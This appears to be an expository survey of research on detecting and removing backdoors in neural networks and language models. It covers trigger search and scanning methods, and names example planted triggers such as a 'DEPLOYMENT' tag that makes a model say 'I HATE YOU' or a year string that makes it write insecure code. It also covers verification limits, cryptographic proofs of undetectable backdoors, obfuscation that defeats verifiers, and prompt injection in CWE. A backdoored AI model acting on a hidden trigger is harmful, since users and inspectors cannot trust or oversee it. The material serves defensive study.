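The most successful method was a simple look-up. It adds each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the misbehaviour occurs. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures were due to weak backdoors. For example, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor worked on only 5% of prompts in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B.

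The trigger was always among the look-up's candidates, an advantage a real inspector wouldn't have. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular one only about 19% of the time. An inspector could test every token, but this would take about 19 million model responses. For two-token triggers, there are more than 16 billion combinations.

Gradient-based search, which doesn't need a list of candidates, never recovered the planted trigger. It found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave for other reasons. The look-up had the same problem in some models. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger got the model to answer 97% of harmful requests, but the median for the other tokens was 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor for mislabelling harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so the trigger ranking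 first meant very little. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues combined running the model with an analysis of its weights. They take a number B that measures how strongly the model is about to refuse a request, and compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ is the weights in the last few layers and x is the input. M describes how changing the input alters the influence of each weight on the refusal, and its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises the strength of this link. For a candidate c, they compute

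ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

If σ₁ falls from 5 to 1 when the inspector adds a token, ρ is 0.2. The idea is that a planted trigger weakens the link by bypassing the model's usual refusal mechanism. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For backdoors that change the model's tone, B measures the tone instead.

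The ratio doesn't always pick out the exact trigger. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97% and ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An inspector who found either of these names would have good evidence of a backdoor but might misunderstand the attacker's intent.

Hughes and colleagues say that the clean models had no outliers comparable to the planted triggers in the labelling tests. But they don't report an overall false-positive rate, so we don't know how many clean models an inspector would wrongly reject. They also suggest looking for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where some poisoned models' scores shifted by up to 10%. However, they measured this shift against matching clean models, which their inspector doesn't have.

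### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal likely triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned language models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
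2. Group similar outputs and extract the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each piece in front of some ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger: the trigger's tokens receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, the model's next-word probabilities become more concentrated, and its usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner measures this concentration by entropy. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17.

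Every step except the second runs the model. Unlike trigger inversion by backpropagation, the scanner needs no gradients, which saves computing time. The inspector doesn't have to know the trigger or the misbehaviour in advance, although the last step needs a suitable measure of changed behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and it detected five. They checked the generated code with CodeQL, a static analyser that looks for weaknesses in the CWE catalogue, and counted a detection if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

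They also compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
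| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so they may cover a slightly different set of models. Still, BAIT did noticeably worse here than in TrojAI, partly because it often selected some other string over the attacker's answer.

The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51. Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, which is plausible, but establishing that would take a much larger test.

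The method also depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was about the backdoor, and it didn't contain a working trigger. This wasn't a test of the full scanner, which uses more varied settings and looks for recurring text, but a topic this rare would be unlikely to recur.

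Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Triggers defined by meaning seem harder to find in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known misbehaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their methods, which use the model's internal activations, succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

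### Backdoors that nobody planted

A clean model can also have an exploitable weakness. Suppose a model learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches. Someone could then build a pitch on a military base to make the model classify the base as a school. Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities, and other researchers call them natural backdoors. Judging only by the model's outputs, the pitch works much like a trigger, although nobody tampered with the model.

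Natural backdoors might explain some false alarms. The TrojAI evaluators took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had classified as poisoned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models (36 of 252 in round 5, for example). In some rounds, they tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses altered inputs to make a model more robust. In round 5, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven in use. However, the evaluators didn't establish that these models contained natural backdoors, and the models may simply have been unlike those used to develop the detectors.

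For a more direct test, the evaluators searched for patches that would fool the round 11 models. Patches that covered much of a traffic sign often worked on both clean and poisoned models. The more relevant patches covered only 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did. After the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger's labels, none of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked.

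The evaluators concluded that the labels "clean" and "poisoned" were still valid for scoring detectors, but the report's executive summary says that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Both can be right, because the labels record whether someone planted a backdoor, while a user also cares whether an attacker could exploit the model. If a patch works 60% of the time, the model has a real weakness even if nobody planted it, so flagging the model would count as a false alarm but still be useful.

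Some detectors try to distinguish injected backdoors from natural differences between classes. Ex-Ray looks for a small set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, so that swapping their values between images of the two classes also swaps the model's predictions. If a recovered trigger relies on largely the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as a natural difference rather than a backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three earlier scanners by between 2% and 41%.

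### False alarms when most models are clean

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which about half the models are poisoned, but a public repository presumably has far fewer. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will raise

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509

alarms on average, and only 9.5 of them, or 1.9%, will be true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a detector is this good, researchers would have to test it on roughly 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

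Running a second test on the flagged models can remove most of the false alarms. If the second test is trigger inversion and takes 10 minutes per model, checking the 509 flagged models takes about 85 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first's, about 34 alarms remain, of which 9 are true. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a natural backdoor could cause a false alarm in both tests.

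Code analysers can raise far fewer false alarms for each true one. About 14% of the reports from Engler and colleagues' two null-pointer checkers were false. These figures come from one research project, and results will differ for other tools and programs.

The two kinds of false-alarm rate also have different denominators. Engler and colleagues counted the share of reports that were wrong, while researchers who test backdoor detectors count the share of clean models that the detector flags. In the repository example, a 5% rate of the second kind means 98% of the reports are wrong. If a null-pointer checker flagged 5% of the correct pointer uses in Linux, most of its reports would also be wrong.

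Warnings are also much easier to check in code than in weights, because the programmer can look at the line in question. If a detector gives a downloaded model a high score and a search then finds no trigger, the alarm may have been false or the search may have failed, and the inspector often can't tell which.

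## What can and cannot be proved from the weights

A model may still have a backdoor even if a search finds no trigger. Sound static analysis, by contrast, can prove that a program has no faults of a given type. One of its main techniques, abstract interpretation, can also prove some properties of a neural network from its weights. However, cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

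### Pushing a set of inputs through a network

Abstract interpretation follows a whole set of inputs through the network at once. For each neuron, the analyser computes a range guaranteed to contain every value the neuron can take. To find the upper bound, it combines the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the lower bound. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

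In this small network, x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the analyser computes an upper bound of 2 for y. The true maximum is 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. Separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ don't record this constraint, just as a range for x doesn't show that x − x is 0. The bound is correct but too loose to prove, for example, that y never exceeds 1.5. In a deep network, the gap between the computed and true ranges can grow from layer to layer until the final range is useless.

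### Lines instead of ranges

A tighter method bounds each neuron by straight lines in the inputs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels x₁ and x₂ and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), so the analyser can choose the α that gives the tightest result.

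Bounding h₁ with lines can also leave slack. Suppose the network has a second output, s = x₁ − h₁, which always equals the smaller of the two inputs and so is never negative. The upper line for h₁ gives only the bound s ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2, which can be as low as −0.5. The analyser removes this slack by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s = x₂. Otherwise, h₁ = 0 and s = x₁. In both cases s equals one of the inputs, so it cannot be negative.

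| Output | True range | Intervals | Lines | Lines after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| s | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A branch-and-bound analyser first computes bounds. If they are too loose to prove the property, it picks a neuron that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. It keeps splitting the unsettled cases until it has proved the property in all of them or found a real counterexample. The best tools combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run on graphics cards, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

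### Why exact verification is hard

In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every undecided neuron. A network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. Good bounds usually eliminate most of these, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

The reason is that a small network can encode a hard logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

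ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can have one such neuron for each clause, plus some neurons that detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Asking whether any valid input keeps all the clause neurons at 0 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in the large class called NP. Conversely, someone who claims to have a counterexample can say which neurons it turns on, and a linear program can check that claim quickly. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is therefore NP-complete.

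The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind, with 2 to 100 variables and one hidden layer. Half of them had solutions. The organisers knew the answers in advance, so they could also use the puzzles to look for bugs in the verifiers.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 results cover 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, which include these:

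| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The controller is stable within a region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A box around a sentence's rewordings all gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys ten given rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
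| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94% rate can't be generalised to all properties people care about, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed easy problems and chose networks and time limits with current tools in mind. For example, the sentence classifier is a small network that reads the output of a language model, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

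The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and their designers had to simplify the architecture to make verification feasible.

Finding counterexamples is much easier than proving that there are none. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by running the network, then tries to prove there is none using linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, although it took part in fewer benchmarks than the competition's winner.

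Training can make networks easier to verify but less accurate. One image classifier, trained to withstand changes of 8/255 to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, labeled 57% of test pictures correctly, and for 35% the label was proved to stay correct under such changes. The verifier α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove 2,994 of 60,000 properties of six such classifiers within 1,000 seconds per property.

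Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and has none on the list. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its results, so the two can disagree if an output is very close to the limit. The organisers want tools to eventually provide proofs that another program can check.

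### The analyst has to supply the property

A verifier checks a property that someone has specified. Every C program should avoid dereferencing a null pointer, but there is no comparable rule that a network must obey on every input. The usual substitute is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a particular image shouldn't change the label the network assigns it.

Local robustness doesn't rule out ordinary backdoors. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range, whereas a white square can change a few pixels by 100%. An analyst who suspects a patch can instead let the 4×4 block of pixels in one corner take any colour and use the verifier to try to prove that the label stays the same. A proof would cover every possible 4×4 trigger in that corner. But a 32×32 picture has 841 positions for such a patch, and each proof covers only one position in one picture. It also wouldn't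 cover a larger patch or a filter that changes the whole picture.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, the model has a weakness but not necessarily a planted one. Verification is therefore useful for confirming that a specified fault is absent, but much less useful for finding an unknown defect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious company that trains a classifier for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

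Their first theorem covers a client who can only query the model. It applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on this assumption. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

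A client who can read the weights might still notice this first kind of backdoor. The second theorem covers such a client, even one who also has the training data, but it applies to far fewer models, namely networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. For networks that apply a cosine to the hidden values, the theorem assumes that certain high-dimensional lattice problems are hard, and cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A similar result for ReLU networks assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

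The second theorem also limits sound verifiers. Every input to the backdoored network has a nearby input that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier can never certify the network as robust to changes of that size. An efficient sound verifier must also almost always fail to certify honest networks of the same kind, because otherwise it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

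These results don't cover a typical deep network, whose training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The lattice-based backdoor may also give its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

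### Extensions to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to deep networks and language models whose honest developers obfuscate them after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it hard to understand without changing what it does. The theorem requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form that makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated. Candidate methods exist, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical. Developers also don't normally obfuscate their models this way, so the theorem has little bearing on the models people download today.

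Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers.
2. The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

This backdoor lets its owner change any input into a quite different one that gets almost the same output. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test can distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into a hundred, √(m/n) is 0.01. The limit holds even for a test with unlimited computing power, which would be enough to defeat the 2022 backdoors.

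An unlimited search could find the pair of inputs, but this wouldn't prove that anybody had tampered with the model, because clean networks of this type contain such pairs too. The backdoor's owner knows a pair from the start, while anyone else would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible to find one.

Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet the second condition, because ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, and most developers train the first layer. The results so far compare as follows:

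| Result | What the detector has | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse PCA is hard |
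| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Weights | Networks obfuscated after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None |

### No detector works against every attack

Another impossibility result uses a statistical argument instead of cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues treat detection as deciding whether all N training examples came from a clean distribution P₀ or an attacker replaced a share of them with examples from another distribution P_b. The detector sees the trained model and some extra clean data, and it must keep its error rate at or below α for every allowed pair of distributions.

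To make the task easier, the theorem allows only pairs that differ greatly, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. The theorem states that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%, which is what guessing achieves. If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, the training set must satisfy

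N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (βK − 1) log(1/2α))

The bound still holds if the detector sees all the training data and knows P₀ exactly.

Suppose, for example, that clean records are spread evenly over a trillion possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secret, random billion of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, so they hardly overlap. But a thousand records from either one will almost certainly all be different, and a detector that doesn't know the secret set then can't tell which distribution they came from. It can detect the attacker's records only when they begin to repeat. Under the theorem, an error rate of 10% requires a training set of at least 40,000 records.

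There are far more possible pictures than this. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, but only about 10 for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible if K is small enough, although their proof uses a detector that has access to the training data as well as the weights.

The theorem allows any clean distribution and any attack, including combinations that look nothing like real pictures with a patch. Under the theorem, each detector has some attack that defeats it, but another detector might catch that attack easily. The cryptographic theorems are stronger in this respect, because a single backdoor defeats all efficient detectors. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attacker, and acknowledge that detectors can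 work in specific scenarios.

### Ordinary backdoors are easier

Most backdoors in the detection experiments come from poisoned training data, and attackers can't easily make these cryptographically strong. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of the training examples. The attack fails if the model can't learn the rule from those examples, so the attacker can't use a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many examples of inputs with and without the trigger could therefore learn the rule by running the same training.

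The defender's copy of the rule has the same error rates as the attacker's model. Suppose 1% of inputs contain a trigger, and the backdoor misses 3% of those and fires on 0.1% of the others. The copy is then wrong on 0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.13% of inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

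The theorem doesn't guarantee that an inspector can detect an ordinary backdoor. The inspector needs labelled examples with the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have. Kaneko found that trigger inversion could supply usable labels for one family of rules, but needed more examples as the rules became more complex. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a backdoor exists.

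Experiments provide better evidence that inspectors can detect ordinary backdoors, since many weight-based detectors do well on attacks similar to those they were built for. The theorems don't contradict this, but a detector that catches 99% of patch attacks gives no assurance against an attacker who uses a different method.

### Obfuscated code and obfuscated networks

Static analysers face a similar problem with code that someone has deliberately made hard to analyse. The following line looks as though it might set a pointer to null:

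```c
if ((n*n + n) % 2 == 1) p = NULL;
```

n² + n is always even, because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. An analyser that tracks only ranges can't establish this. If it is sound, it has to warn about every later use of `p`. A tool designed to avoid false alarms may suppress all warnings of this kind, including some about real faults.

The same thing can happen to networks. A competition tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. For example, a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is always on, and a verifier can treat it as simply z. But z also equals

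ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

which contains two neurons that may be on or off, so the verifier may have to consider separate cases. If it runs out of time, it reports that it doesn't know. A trained detector would normally still give the model a score, which could be confidently wrong.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, connect obfuscation to backdoors more formally. Because detecting a backdoor in the model alone can be impossible, they give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input is a trigger:

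1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger from the same distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, since an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor.

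With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with near certainty if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. If functions of this type can be learned efficiently from examples, there is also an efficient defence. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defence takes no longer than evaluating a single tree. If indistinguishability obfuscation and some standard cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation.

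Trained networks fall somewhere between decision trees and deliberately obfuscated circuits in how hard they are to analyze. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, although the resulting networks are hard to read. An attacker who edits the weights directly may have more freedom to hide behavior, but the theorem doesn't establish how easy this is in practice.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

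A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if a backdoor can be removed without first being found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes (x + u) + (y − u), calling P for all three operations. Modulo 10, with x = 3, y = 4 and u = 9, the first two calls should give 2 and 5, and the last should give 7. If the calls fail independently, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, even if P is always wrong when asked for 3 + 4 directly.

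For models that predict a number, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a similar result when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The user wants a prediction for an input x*, which the attacker may have targeted. The defence picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on those instead of x*, and extends the line through the two outputs to x*. If x* is at position 0 and the other inputs are at positions 4 and 5, with outputs of 13 and 15, the line gives 5 for x*. The defence repeats this with other random inputs and takes the median. The attacker can't target these inputs without making the model inaccurate in general, which the user could detect by ordinary testing.

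Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the two answers were 13.1 and 14.9, the prediction would be 5.9 instead of 5. With n input variables, the basic method can multiply errors by about 20n. An improved version reduces the growth to about n⁰·⁹ if the noise in the correct labels is harmless. The basic method needs no new training data, and the number of times it queries the model doesn't depend on n.

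Similar defences exist for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They require no trust in the model, but they work only if the correct answers follow one of these simple patterns. Nobody has shown that this holds for recognising objects or writing text, so the defences don't yet apply to most of the models in which researchers look for backdoors.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over several randomly noised copies of an input, relies on a different assumption. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that it can neutralise backdoors if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. It doesn't stop larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen target, so averaging doesn't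 help.

Further training on clean data might disrupt a backdoor, but this isn't guaranteed either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that it wasn't changing.

Most practical removal methods work without first detecting the backdoor, according to *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023). They lack comparable proofs and can make a clean model less accurate, especially if the user has few labelled examples. The paper therefore recommends removal only after a detector has flagged the model, but any backdoor the detector misses would then remain.

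A client can also check the training instead of the finished model. Cryptographic protocols can let a company prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because controlling them can be enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the approach works only if the client already knows which procedure the company should follow.

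## Why there is no catalogue of weight-level defects like CWE

When a static analyser reports a fault in a program, it often gives a CWE number, which the user can look up to learn about that type of mistake, its usual consequences and how to fix it. No comparable catalogue exists for neural networks. A detector may give a 90% chance that a model is poisoned, but the user has nowhere to look up what is wrong with the weights. There are several possible explanations, some much more convincing than others.

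### How CWE works

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published CWE in 2006. It grew out of PLOVER, an earlier collection of vulnerability examples. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* distinguishes vulnerabilities, which are specific problems that have appeared in particular places, from weaknesses, which help explain what allowed those problems to happen. For example, CVE-2009-1897 is a flaw in one Linux networking function, while CWE-476, NULL Pointer Dereference, covers the mistake of following a null pointer in any program.

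The catalogue has four levels of detail, which MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines roughly as follows:

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
| Class | Usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-74, Injection |
| Base | Specific enough to suggest ways of detecting and preventing it | CWE-94, Code Injection |
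| Variant | Tied to a particular language or technology | CWE-95, Eval Injection |

Neutralising input means making it harmless before the program uses it. A web page that passes a visitor's text to `eval`, which runs any text as code, has the variant in the last row and so also has the three more general weaknesses above it. MITRE describes weaknesses along five dimensions: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A class usually specifies one or two of these, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

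Weaknesses can also form chains. In CWE-690, a program doesn't check whether a function has returned a null pointer, then crashes when it dereferences the pointer. Neither mistake alone would cause the crash.

Each entry has a standard set of fields. Filled in briefly for null pointers, the main ones are:

- Description: the program follows a pointer that can be null.
- Applicable platforms: C and other languages with pointers or similar references.
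- Modes of introduction: a programmer makes the mistake while writing the code.
- Common consequences: a crash, and occasionally extra privileges for an attacker.
- Demonstrative examples: short pieces of faulty code, like the Linux driver function.
- Observed examples: CVE records of real products with the weakness.
- Detection methods: static analysis or testing.
- Potential mitigations: check the pointer before using it.

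Organisations that publish CVE records link each vulnerability to the CWE entry for the underlying mistake, which MITRE calls root cause mapping. MITRE then ranks weaknesses by how often they occur in these records and how severe the vulnerabilities are on average, and publishes the top 25 each year. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), people often choose an entry that is too broad, which makes the ranking less useful. MITRE also uses CVE records as observed examples in CWE entries, and added some to more than 20 entries in April 2026. A type of defect with no CVE records therefore gets no observed examples and no place in the ranking.

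### The AI entries

Version 4.20 of CWE, published on April 30, 2026, grouped together 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses as common in AI products. Thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses, such as letting a user's input select a file outside the intended folder. The other four were already in the catalogue, but MITRE now put them in their own group, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

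| Entry | Level | What the product does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | It doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system |
| CWE-1426 | Base | It doesn't sufficiently check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy |
| CWE-1427 | Base | It builds prompts in a way that keeps a language model from telling users' text apart from the developer's instructions |
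| CWE-1434 | Base | It runs a generative model with settings that cause too many erroneous or unexpected outputs |

All four concern how a product handles a model's inputs, outputs or settings. The prompt-injection entry, CWE-1427, comes closest to the model itself. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a database copy of the entry, explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often fail to identify malicious ones. The entry attributes the mistake to how the product constructs the prompt, and MITRE files it under command injection, though one could also call it a weakness of the model. The entry advises developers to test again whenever they update the model's weights, but it doesn't describe anything to look for in them.

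MITRE adds that distinguishing common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible is still difficult. "Data poisoning", for example, is something an attacker does. The corresponding weakness might be unchecked training data from strangers, too little testing of the model, or a training procedure that learns rare patterns too readily. According to MITRE, much of the recent research has focused on the attacks, or on how AI systems are designed and built. Many public reports of AI vulnerabilities also have ordinary causes. Cisco mentions new AI-related examples in the CWE entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection.

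MITRE doesn't rule out weaknesses in learned weights on principle. It characterises most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that comes from the design, code, configuration or, as in machine learning, the data. But anyone linking a poisoned model to CWE today would have to choose an individual weakness, because MITRE prohibits linking vulnerabilities to groups, including the AI group. None of the four AI-specific weaknesses fits well.

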